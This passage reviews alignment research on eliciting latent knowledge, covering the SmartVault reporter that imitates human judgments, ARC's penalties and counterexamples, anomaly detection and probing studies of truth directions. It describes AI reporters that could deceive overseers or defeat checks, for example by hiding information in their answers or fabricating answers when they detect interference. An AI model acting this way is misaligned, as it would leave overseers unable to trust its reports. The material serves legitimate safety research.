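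The first two rows are connected because a linear head can't run inference in a Bayes net, so it can simulate a human only if the strong model has already computed what the human would say. A SmartVault predictor that has learned only about vaults and cameras might never compute this. In that case, its linear reporter couldn't copy most human mistakes, though an unrestricted reporter could still learn to.

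Christiano and colleagues thought that if a predictor already models humans, a reporter trained jointly with it would almost inevitably reuse that model. They still chose to study reporters that model humans from scratch, which they thought was the more general problem because a reporter prevented from reusing the predictor's model could still build its own. For a language model pretrained on human writing, reuse is the more natural worry, and whether such models encode other people's answers is an empirical question.

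The standards in the last row determine what counts as a problem. The report rejects a training strategy if it fails in any plausible world, however unlikely, and Christiano put the chance that a solution exists by that standard at perhaps 50%. A model that encodes both $f$ and $g$ is conceivable, so the linear construction is enough to reject plain training on flawed labels. Weak-to-strong research uses an average-case standard, so it matters how often and how closely real models resemble such a model.

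Rare failures matter in practice because the SmartVault searches for plans that look good. A reporter that is wrong about one plan in ten thousand has a very low average error, but a search over a million plans would still encounter about a hundred that the reporter gets wrong. The search may well pick one of them if faking good footage is easier than stopping a thief.

### Is the direct translator simpler?

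If the labels don't determine which reporter the model learns, the outcome depends on which one training finds more easily. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes the optimistic view, which in his experience many machine-learning researchers share. On this view, a model that does its task well must already understand the situation, so reporting what it believes may be natural and simple to learn. In the Bayes net example, the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator needs the whole human model and a way to do inference in it, even to answer a single question.

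One reply is that the simulator's size depends only on the human's model, whereas the translator grows with the gap between the two models. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell, but the humans see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or glide. The translator must store the exact cell pattern of each kind of object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells in the patterns. The human's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so for large enough objects the simulator is the simpler reporter.

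Another reply applies when the predictor already models humans. In *Teaching ML*, Christiano imagines a world model that takes a trillion bits to specify. An honest head needs another 10,000 bits to translate between the model and natural language. A head that predicts human answers might need only 1,000, because it just has to point to the part of the world model that represents what people write in the training set.

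The post proposes training both heads together and requiring them to agree on a trusted set of questions. Few models of human behaviour would make the heads agree, so the honest head helps to specify the human part of the world model. In the best case, this saves as many bits as the honest head adds, which is 10,000. Christiano says that this can at most remove the bias towards imitation, and that favouring honesty also requires labels on questions where ordinary human answers are wrong. A follow-up written with his help, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, found many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

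Neither side's argument carries over directly to the linear construction, since both heads are single directions with the same number of weights. The model already learned to translate and to simulate during pretraining. The remaining question is which answer pretraining makes more salient, and the lengths of the two descriptions are of little help in predicting that.

The report comes closest to the linear construction in its appendix on interpretability. There, Christiano and colleagues say that getting an answer out of a model is relatively straightforward if a single neuron holds it. One risk is finding a neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond" instead, but they suggest that its relationships to other neurons could rule it out. They consider the hard cases to be those where a human concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals. The linear construction is therefore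 an easy case of ELK by the report's standards, but plain training still fails on it because the labels are wrong.

### Regularizers when each answer is a single direction

The report describes five kinds of penalty on the human simulator and a possible way around each. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for further ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Nearly all the counterexamples rely on a clever reporter or a very complicated predictor. The linear construction has neither, so we can ask which of the penalties would separate the head $(1/a, 0)$, which gives $f$, from the head $(0, 1/b)$, which gives $g$.

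Several of the proposals in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* end up favoring whichever is more salient in the strong model, the truth or the supervisor's answer. For example, the report proposes a penalty on complexity, which its pseudocode measures as the sum of squared weights. That sum is $1/a^2$ for the truth and $1/b^2$ for the supervisor's answer.

A prize-winning proposal would require the reporter to be continuous. For example, in a series of thefts, the robber puts up a screen showing the untouched room, faster each time. Once the screen goes up between two frames of video, the human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although the world has hardly changed. ARC's counterexample is a predictor whose internal state is discontinuous, such as a list of sentences in which adding the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning. For a linear head, the output can change by at most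 the length of $w$ times the size of the change in $h(x)$, so a penalty on jumps is another penalty on large weights.

The most popular family of winning proposals rewards the reporter if its answers are useful to a second AI, most often one that tries to guess the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center objects that the reporter could hide extra information in its wording, or in its answers to questions that no human can check. A linear head that outputs one number can hide little extra information, but its most useful answer may still not be the honest one. If $f$ and $g$ have correlation $r$, the second AI can reconstruct $(af, bg)$ with a squared error of $b^2(1 - r^2)$ when it receives $f$, and $a^2(1 - r^2)$ when it receives $g$. The reward is therefore higher for the truth only if $a > b$.

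Two other penalties in the report would not distinguish between the linear heads. The first, on computation time, is meant to count against the human simulator because simulating a human takes work, though it could fail if the inference is easy on the training questions and the predictor is enormous. Both linear heads take the same time. The second penalizes reporters that work with many different predictors. The human simulator reads only the footage, so it would work with any predictor that stores footage in the same way. (A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it has and answering nonsense if it's the wrong one.) But both linear heads would fail with another model, because they read particular directions in one model's representation.

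Limiting how many of the predictor's activations the reporter may use doesn't help either when the truth and the supervisor's answer each take up one feature. If the truth is spread over more features than the supervisor's answer, the penalty favors the supervisor's answer. Compressing the predictor's state to what the training answers require has a similar problem, because with flawed labels the most useful number to keep is $g$.

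The remaining ideas could help, but only with something beyond weak labels and one frozen representation. The report's penalty on downstream variables favours reporters that use facts the predictor computes early. The predictor may compute that a robber takes the diamond before it computes the footage, and only the human simulator needs the footage. But if a robber hacks the camera before deciding whether to steal, what the human will believe is settled before the truth is. Applying this penalty to a deep network would mean attaching heads at several layers and preferring the earliest one that works. The penalty can't tell the directions apart within a single layer.

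A related winning proposal is to change the predictor's state until the reporter's answer flips, rerun the rest of the predictor and ask a human whether the new answers make sense. If the network computes the supervisor's answer from the truth, changing $f$ should change $g$, but changing $g$ should not change $f$. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that checks some fixed signal for signs of interference and, if it finds them, makes up suitable answers. A linear head can't switch behaviour like that, so the test might work better here than in the general problem.

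The same is true of checks for consistency across inputs. In the report's example, a harmless-looking action is the first step of a hack. After it, tampering has a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond has a 1% chance, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A human who doesn't understand the action thinks that both are equally unlikely. The human simulator therefore reports a 25% chance of each, but only a 0.5% chance that both happened, because either one is enough to explain the footage. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%. The direct translator's answers, 49% and 1%, show no such pattern. An unrestricted reporter could add fake correlations to pass this check. A linear head can't plan a deception, so a relation that $f$ satisfies and $g$ violates would count against any head that relies heavily on $g$. The check still requires that someone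 knows the relation and that the supervisor's errors violate it.

Another winning proposal trains reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors and penalizes large changes from one reporter to the next. It could fail if a stronger predictor represents the world in an entirely new way. For a linear head, the proposal amounts to choosing good starting weights. Their benefit lasts if the labels are error-free, because training never changes the weights along directions in which the training inputs don't vary, but it eventually disappears with unlimited flawed labels.

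### Extrapolating to a better supervisor

Some entrants proposed training on answers from increasingly careful overseers, hoping the model would generalize to the truth. ARC replied that the model might only learn to simulate an overseer somewhat better than the best one in training. If each answer is tagged with its overseer's quality, the model might learn how the data were made, and behave badly when given a tag that process could never have produced.

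*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies much the same idea to language models. It trains a model under oversight of varying quality, then conditions it on an "ideal" evaluator in deployment.

In the linear case, whether extrapolation gives the truth depends on how the errors shrink. Suppose two supervisors answer $g_1 = f + e_1$ and $g_2 = f + e_2$, where $f$ is the truth, and the model continues the trend by outputting $g_2 + t(g_2 - g_1)$. If the better supervisor's errors are exactly half the worse one's, $t = 1$ gives the truth. But extrapolation can only remove the kinds of error that better oversight has already started to reduce, because an error that both supervisors share cancels out of $g_2 - g_1$ and so remains at every $t$.

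### Detecting disagreement instead of choosing an answer

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later changed its approach. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022) proposed looking for the normal reason behind a prediction. One collects cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe, and finds an explanation of how the model's internal computation produces that prediction. One then checks whether the same explanation applies to a new plan, and flags the plan if the diamond appears safe for some other reason. ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and named finding one as a central problem.

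The two-feature example shows why flagging a disagreement between $f$ and $g$ can be easier than choosing the true answer. After training on questions where $f$ and $g$ always agree, a new question on which they disagree is off the line that contains all the training inputs. A detector can flag this even if $b$ is larger than $a$ and the trained head answers wrongly. But the detector needs a trusted set of examples, because if the supervisor was already wrong about a tenth of the training questions, disagreement between $f$ and $g$ is normal in the data.

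A real representation also changes for many harmless reasons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of a model that has never seen a robbery attempt in training. When the vault stops a robber with a new defence, the diamond is safe for an unusual reason, and the detector may flag the plan along with the hacks. ARC suggested tracing the readings of two separate sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, back to the point where their causes meet, but had not settled whether this would work.

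ARC also recommended that experimenters work on anomaly detection rather than on ELK directly, because existing models "don't pose hard instances of ELK". It saw very little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator in the toy problems it proposed, and expected ordinary training to work. That judgement is from 2022 and assumes clean training examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested detectors that use a model's internal features, and some separated normal from anomalous behaviour well on some tasks.

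## Do language models encode other people's answers alongside the truth?

The construction needs a representation from which a linear head can decode both the true answer and the supervisor's. Researchers look for such encodings with probes, which are heads fitted to a frozen model's internal activations to test what can be decoded from them. Most of the evidence on whether models encode other people's beliefs comes from stories in which the prompt reveals what a character thinks. A few newer studies look at real people's mistakes.

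### Beliefs that a story supplies

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories from the BigToM dataset. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement about the pitcher's contents followed each version. The probes had to predict whether the statement was true for an all-knowing observer and whether Noor would think it was true.

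Zhu and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. (These are unrelated to the linear heads fitted to labels.) Many attention heads encoded the observer's answer. Most encoded nothing usable about Noor's answer, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy on validation examples. A four-way probe could also decode both answers at once from individual attention heads.

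Across the two versions, Noor's belief agrees with the truth exactly half the time, so neither the truth alone nor whether Noor missed the swap predicts it. A linear probe can succeed only if the network has already combined the two, as in the product $f(1 - 2c)$, where $f$ is the truth and $c$ is an error flag.

The encoding also affected the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction that the four-way probe associated with "true for the character, false for the observer". Accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while pushing in random directions left it at 33%. Accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same intervention raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74%, but it mostly traded one kind of mistake for the other, since the share of stories answered correctly in both versions rose only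 from 37% to 38%.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up on several model families found that belief representations become better and more reliable with model size and instruction tuning. If the same holds for representations of supervisors' beliefs, larger students should find it easier to copy their supervisors. However, Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied less.

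Two studies from 2026 make these results less worrying for weak-to-strong training. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used prompts like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and swapped small parts of the model's internal state between prompts to find which parts control the answer. In Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models, the part that holds the colour does not encode whether that colour is believed or real. A separate part, active at the question, selects which of the two colours the model retrieves. The parts that select belief and reality are nearly orthogonal.

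If models generally work this way, they may compute another person's answer only when the prompt calls for it. The representation of a question that never mentions the supervisor would then not contain the supervisor's answer. Zhu and colleagues did decode both answers from the same place, but their prompts ended with a statement rather than a question, so nothing in them indicated which perspective the model should take. Fine-tuning the whole network, however, could teach the model to select the supervisor's perspective every time.

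Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, asked whether the mechanism models use to track beliefs is specific to beliefs. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, they found attention heads that respond when a character's belief no longer matches the world. Mostly the same heads respond when a photograph is out of date or a copied Python list no longer matches the original. The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. A steering direction taken from the photograph prompts changed answers about beliefs slightly more than one taken from belief prompts.

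A model can pass false-belief tests by tracking outdated information, even if it has learned nothing about how people make mistakes. In weak-to-strong training, the model is usually given only the question, so it would have to predict its particular supervisor's mistakes from that.

### Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) came closer to this by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a result if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob answers according to whether the second sentence contains a word like "not". Fine-tuning each of eight base models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets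 produced 96 models.

The main experiment trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Results are in AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer, even though the model now output Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In later layers, some probes switched to Bob's answers.

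A harder version of the experiment trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best probe scored 0.79, which closes about 75% of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts (0.53) and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts (0.87).

The comparison's two reference points matter more to the construction than the transfer result does. In Bob's prompts, a probe fitted to correct labels on the last layer's activations reached about 0.86. A probe fitted to Bob's labels, on the same layer and in the same kind of prompt, reached only 0.53 against the truth on hard questions. On subtraction it reached 0.37, meaning it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. The linear head trained on flawed labels learned the flaws even though the activations contained the truth.

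The model also showed some sign of encoding Bob's answers when Bob isn't mentioned. Probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts did not follow the model's output when Mallen and colleagues applied them to Alice's prompts.

This is the clearest case of the construction in a trained language model, but the experimenters created it by fine-tuning each model on thousands of examples of Bob's behaviour. Several of Bob's rules also depend only on which words are in the prompt. The experiment shows that a network can hold both sets of answers in linear form, but not that pretraining on human text makes a network encode a human supervisor's answers alongside the truth in this way.

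### What people of another era believed

The best candidate for an encoding that pretraining produces on its own comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). The study mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin. For each persona, another language model wrote 120 false statements that people of the time believed (for example, that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves) and 120 that people of the time would also have rejected.

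A probe separated the era's false beliefs from other falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was almost exactly orthogonal to that of a truth probe trained on 800 true and 800 false statements. The cosine between them was −0.003, while two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Whether a falsehood was believed in the era had little effect on the truth probe's score, which averaged −1.10 for the era's false beliefs and −0.97 for the other falsehoods, compared with 0.41 for statements true both then and now.

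This looks like the two-feature example, with the truth along one axis and a group's opinion along another. Orthogonality does not protect against copying, since the two directions in that example are orthogonal too.

However, the 95.2% accuracy may come from differences in content between the two sets of statements, which came from different instructions. One asked for "genuine misconceptions, superseded theories", and the other allowed fabricated historical claims and wrong facts. A probe could tell a discarded theory from an invented event even if the model didn't encode who believed what. A classifier that sees only the words would show how much of the accuracy comes from this difference, but the study compares the probe with random directions instead.

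The probe was also trained only on statements that are false today, so it covers the falsehoods a Victorian supervisor would accept but not the truths they would reject. A full encoding of the supervisor's answers would also have to separate truths that people accepted at the time from truths they rejected, such as germ theory before the 1850s. Testing the same probe on true statements would be a simple check.

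Role-play itself hardly changed how the model encoded truth. Fine-tuning on in-character answers moved the encoding of the era's false beliefs only 5% of the way from that of a typical false statement to that of a typical true one, and more intensive character training moved it 12%. A model can therefore learn to assert someone else's errors while the truth stays decodable, which agrees with what Burns and colleagues found after training on weak labels.

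Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's part of the conversation, so their model wasn't making the claims itself. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses that three models wrote themselves, either as an ordinary assistant or as a character such as a flat-earther. They put the true and the false response under the same character's instructions and tested whether existing probes could still distinguish them.

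Several couldn't. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33 AUROC. One reason was that the probes' training data had let them confuse truth with obedience. When the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it, nearly all the earlier probes scored below chance. Some also partly followed a character's private belief, as in a prompt stating that "Nora" believes $7 \times 6 = 13$. (Probes trained without labels can also end up finding a character's opinion.)

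A new probe, trained on simple facts plus questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer, reached 0.98 in the flat-earther setting, so the truth was decodable there. The earlier probes missed it because the true answer in their training data was also the one that followed the instructions. Similarly, in the SmartVault, the truth and the human's answer coincide on the questions that humans get right.

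### Mistakes that real people make

Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, looked for real students' misconceptions in six frozen models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used Eedi, a set of multiple-choice maths questions in which teachers have labelled wrong options with the misconceptions behind them. For example, a student solving an inequality may apply the same operation where the inverse is needed. Only 23 misconceptions had at least 15 examples, which left 565 wrong options to study.

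Linear probes given a question and a wrong option identified the correct misconception out of 23 in 41% to 47% of cases. With the question alone, they did so in 40% to 45%. Always guessing the most common misconception would be correct in 9.6%. The test questions covered topics absent from the training questions, so the probes had not just memorized topics. Nonlinear probes did no better, which suggests that linear probes can decode whatever information is there.

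As a control, Kavuri and colleagues checked whether probes could also predict the letter of the correct option from the question alone. The probes failed, but any probe should fail this test, since the letters mean nothing until the options appear. A baseline using only word counts would have been more useful. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may rely partly on surface features, and that properties of the question may explain part of the result.

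The probes also provide less than the construction needs, because they identify which misconception a wrong option reflects but not whether a given student would choose it. The public Eedi data don't include how often students picked each option, so nobody could use the data to predict a supervisor's actual answers.

Researchers can more easily study how often people fail. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster et al., 2026) used about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, each with a difficulty score based on students' results. Linear probes, applied to Qwen2.5-Math and GPT-OSS-20B before the models had written anything, ranked the problems by human difficulty with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87. For the model's own success rate, the same kind of probe reached a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64.

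These models encode what students find hard more accessibly than what the models themselves find hard. But a linear model of the words in the problem reached 0.72 to 0.74, so much of the signal is in the wording. Like $c$ above, difficulty is only an error flag, which isn't enough for a linear head to copy a supervisor.

When the supervisor is a language model, its errors can also depend on the input. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026), language models labelled items in networks such as CiteSeer, a collection of linked scientific papers. Among items with the same true label, the models' accuracy varied from one cluster of similar items to another. This was still true on two of the datasets after the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. A student that represents the clusters could learn where such a supervisor goes wrong without modelling the supervisor.

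### Is the truth direction only the majority's answer?

Like the supervisor's answers, the truth direction is in doubt. It may represent what most texts say rather than what is true.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that a network that only predicts text would encode truth because false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so recognizing one falsehood helps to predict the next. In a collection of annotated news articles, about 2.1% of the event mentions were certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered independently.

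To isolate the effect, they trained small transformers on sequences of two facts, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$ both facts were correct, and otherwise both attributes were random. If there are very many possible attributes, a network that works out from the first fact which case it is in lowers its average loss on the second by

$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1 - \rho)\log_2(1 - \rho) \text{ bits}.$$

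This is one bit when half the sequences are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The encoding appears in two phases. The network first memorizes which attribute goes with which subject. Later it learns to subtract the attribute it has just read from the one it has memorized. If they match, they cancel and leave a shorter vector. A normalization step then rescales all vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear head can detect.

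This mechanism depends only on the training data, not on the facts themselves. In the toy setting, the "true" attribute is the one that occurs most often with its subject in that data. If most texts on some topic repeated the same misconception, the mechanism would mark it as true. The supposed truth direction would then match the answer of a human supervisor who shared the misconception, and the real answer might not be encoded anywhere.

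The role-play study can't rule this out, because modern texts mostly contradict the beliefs it tested. Common misconceptions are a better test. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) probed 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters for whether an answer was correct. Some of the questions were designed to elicit popular errors, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. On those questions, the probes did far better than methods based on the models' own stated or measured uncertainty. This is some evidence that models encode more than the popular answer.

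It isn't decisive, since reference works give Canberra as Australia's capital, and text that states the capital outright may well be right most of the time. Probes trained on a single dataset performed close to chance on others, but training on several datasets together raised AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91. A probe trained only on misconceptions could be detecting whether an answer sounds like a myth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports better transfer, from simple statements to their logical combinations and to question answering, but finds consistent truth directions only in the more capable models.

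The explanation in terms of shared falsehoods also implies, though Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments don't test this, that pretraining would reward a model for encoding the errors of a group of writers who tend to make the same mistakes. The reason is the same as for encoding truth, since recognizing the group helps the model predict the group's next mistake. The strength of that encoding should depend on how much of the training text the group wrote, and the people who label data for AI developers may have written very little of it.

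### Decodable is not the same as used

Researchers who use probes usually warn that a model may not use what a probe can decode. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), for example, probes decoded a model's beliefs about a user's flight preferences. The quality of the decoded beliefs did not predict the quality of the model's choices, and the researchers could not tell whether the model was using the beliefs.

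This warning matters less than usual when weak-to-strong training freezes the model's representations, because the newly trained head can use any linearly decodable feature, including one that the rest of the network ignores. Whether the network already uses a feature matters more when training changes the whole network, since features already connected to the output are probably quicker to exploit.

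A more serious problem is that a flexible probe can succeed by learning the task itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed also testing each probe on a control task, which has the same format but arbitrary labels. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) recounts that popular probes were highly accurate even on control tasks. High accuracy is evidence of an encoding only if the same probe does much worse on the control task.

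### A direct test

A direct test of the premise would need a large set of questions with both a supervisor's answers $g$ and the true answers $f$, and a strong model that sees only the questions. The head should predict the supervisor's error, $e = g - f$, rather than $g$ itself. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, a head that decodes only the truth already predicts $g$ with 90% accuracy, so predicting $g$ accurately would show very little.

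Fit the head on some topics and test it on others. If $\hat e(x)$ is its prediction, the share of the error that it accounts for on the held-out questions is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat e(x) - e(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e(x)^2\big]}.$$

With enough labels, $R$ approaches $\|e_{\parallel}\|^2 / \|e\|^2$. When the truth is linearly decodable, this limit equals the share of the supervisor's squared error that a student trained on weak labels would inherit.

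The baseline for $R$ should be its value when the representation contains only the truth, which can be above zero. In the two-feature example, this value is $0.04/0.4 = 10\%$, because the supervisor's errors are always in the direction away from the true answer. Adding an encoding of $g$ with noise variance 0.36 raises $R$ to 55%, and adding a perfect encoding raises it to 100%.

A suitable control task shuffles the errors among questions that have the same true answer and similar human difficulty. This keeps the error rate and the link between errors and difficulty, but removes any information about which particular questions this supervisor gets wrong. With yes-or-no questions, the control would again score 10% in the two-feature example, even if $g$ were perfectly encoded. The score on the real errors minus the score on the shuffled ones measures what the representation encodes about the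 supervisor beyond difficulty.

Two further comparisons would help to interpret a positive result. A head given only word counts would show whether the errors are predictable from the question's wording. Such errors are just as easy to copy, but predicting them would not be evidence that the model simulates people. Testing the original head on a second person's errors would show whether it has learned one supervisor's habits or mistakes that many people share.

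The test needs a lot of data. If the representation has 4,000 features and the supervisor gets a tenth of the questions wrong, 40,000 answers contain only 4,000 errors, one for each feature. A weak result from a small sample could mean that the errors aren't encoded or that they are encoded weakly. Repeating the fit with more and more labels would distinguish these cases, and doing the same for the truth would show whether a head learns the truth or the error first. The last step is to train a student on the supervisor's labels, using the same frozen representation, and check whether it inherits the share of the error that $R$ predicts.

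## Can other training signals pick out the truth direction?

Researchers have tried training signals other than agreement with the supervisor, either alongside the weak labels or in place of them. If the representation encodes both the truth $f$ and the supervisor's answer $g$, a method can find the truth only if its reward or starting point favours $f$ over $g$.

### Confidence in the student's own answers

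The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues is meant to let the student learn what the supervisor intends without imitating its mistakes. Let $p$ be the student's probability of "yes", $g$ the supervisor's label (now 1 for yes and 0 for no) and $\hat y$ the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

$$(1 - \alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p, g) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(p, \hat y),$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the student's own answer. This is the same as ordinary training on the blended label $(1-\alpha)g + \alpha \hat y$.

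Suppose the supervisor wrongly says yes and the student leans towards no. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the blended label is 0.25, so the student keeps answering no. But if the student leans towards yes, the blended label is 1, and training makes the student more confident in the supervisor's mistake.

So when a head can express both $f$ and $g$, either answer can persist once $\alpha$ is above ½. The supervisor's answers still have the lower loss. If the supervisor is wrong on a tenth of the questions, a head that copies it can reach zero loss, while a head that follows the truth can't get below about 0.056. But gradient descent leaves the truthful head in place, because each step treats $\hat y$ as a fixed label.

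The outcome therefore depends on which answer the student rates more likely when the confidence loss becomes strong. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students, so $\alpha$ passed ½ after about 13% of training. As the early-stopping calculation showed, the student can rate a salient truth more likely at that stage and the supervisor's answer more likely later, but the confidence loss can prevent that change.

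The results fit this account. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Stopping at the best moment would have added only about 5 percentage points of PGR with this loss, compared with 15 with plain training, so students drifted less towards the supervisor's errors. The loss did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and most of its benefit disappeared when the prompt contained the weak label.

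Burns and colleagues also set the cutoff for rounding so that half of each batch counted as yes. This requires knowing roughly how many true answers are yes, and they consider it practical only for tasks with few possible answers. Stronger weight penalties and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) brought no significant improvement, although weight penalties should also favour salient features.

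### Consistency between a statement and its negation

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains without any labels. It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No", and records the model's activations for both. After normalizing each group to remove the trace of the last word, it fits a linear head with a sigmoid output $p$ by minimizing the sum over questions of

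$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is zero if one of the probabilities is 0, which rules out answering 0.5 to everything.

A supervisor who is consistently wrong gets a loss of zero. For example, a Victorian physicist who is certain that light travels through an aether gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, just as they would be for someone certain of the truth. The loss does penalize inconsistency, so a supervisor who accepts both a claim and its negation scores $1 + 1 = 2$ on that question.

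Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, a zero-loss probe can classify the questions by that property. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear head can express that probe. But if the activations linearly encode the supervisor's verdict on each text, a linear head can reproduce the verdict with a loss arbitrarily close to zero.

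Farquhar and colleagues then tested which property CCS finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They altered prompts by adding a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." With these prompts, CCS and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the sentiment of the review. A head trained on true labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the truth was decodable too.

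In a subtler test, worked examples in the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, but the prompt never stated her opinion on the question at hand. On new texts about companies, almost half of 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave Alice's answer instead of the true one. The other unsupervised methods were mostly right.

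These probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the film-review test, a feature that detects whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the last word of the prompt would give the same results. Such a feature would be just as harmful if Alice were the supervisor.

One of the other methods was principal component analysis (PCA), which here finds the direction along which the differences between the activations for $x^+$ and $x^-$ vary most. PCA does not use consistency, yet it agreed with CCS more often than their accuracies alone would predict, and Scott Emmons estimated that it is 97–98% as effective as CCS. In the two-feature example, with the truth at size $a$ and the supervisor's answer at size $b$, PCA answers correctly whenever $a > b$. Training on weak labels with a penalty requires the stricter condition $a^2 r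 > b^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two answers. Dropping the weak labels therefore removes a bias towards the supervisor, but the result still depends on salience.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that extra consistency checks would not solve the problem, because a capable model can simulate other people's beliefs, and those beliefs are also largely consistent. Another suggestion is to list all the consistent, truth-like features and pick out the model's own knowledge by hand, but they doubt the list would be short, since predicting internet text rewards a model for representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

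CCS can still be useful when combined with weak labels. In work by Wen and colleagues, AI agents found a method that gives little weight to training examples where a CCS probe's answer and the weak label differ. The method then adjusts the student so that its preference between two chat replies is confident and stays the same when the replies swap places. It reached a PGR of 0.93 on chat preferences. If the probe had found the supervisor's answer, its output would have matched the wrong labels and the method would have kept them, so for this pair of models the probe probably found something closer to the truth. However, the agents could submit predictions without limit and see a PGR computed from true labels, so true labels helped select the method.

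### Labels that predict each other

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searches for a coherent set of labels and then trains the model on them. It scores a labelled set $D$ by

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, \text{all other labelled examples}\big) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label $y_i$ when its prompt contains the other examples with their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. Without this term, giving every example the same label would score well.

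The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps ones that lower it, so that it doesn't get stuck at a local maximum.

Training on ICM's labels worked as well as training on true labels for checking solutions to school maths problems and for judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. It worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which of two chat replies is more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues also tried a task the model does much better than people, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. ICM reached 80% accuracy, the same as with true labels, while people were right about 60% of the time.

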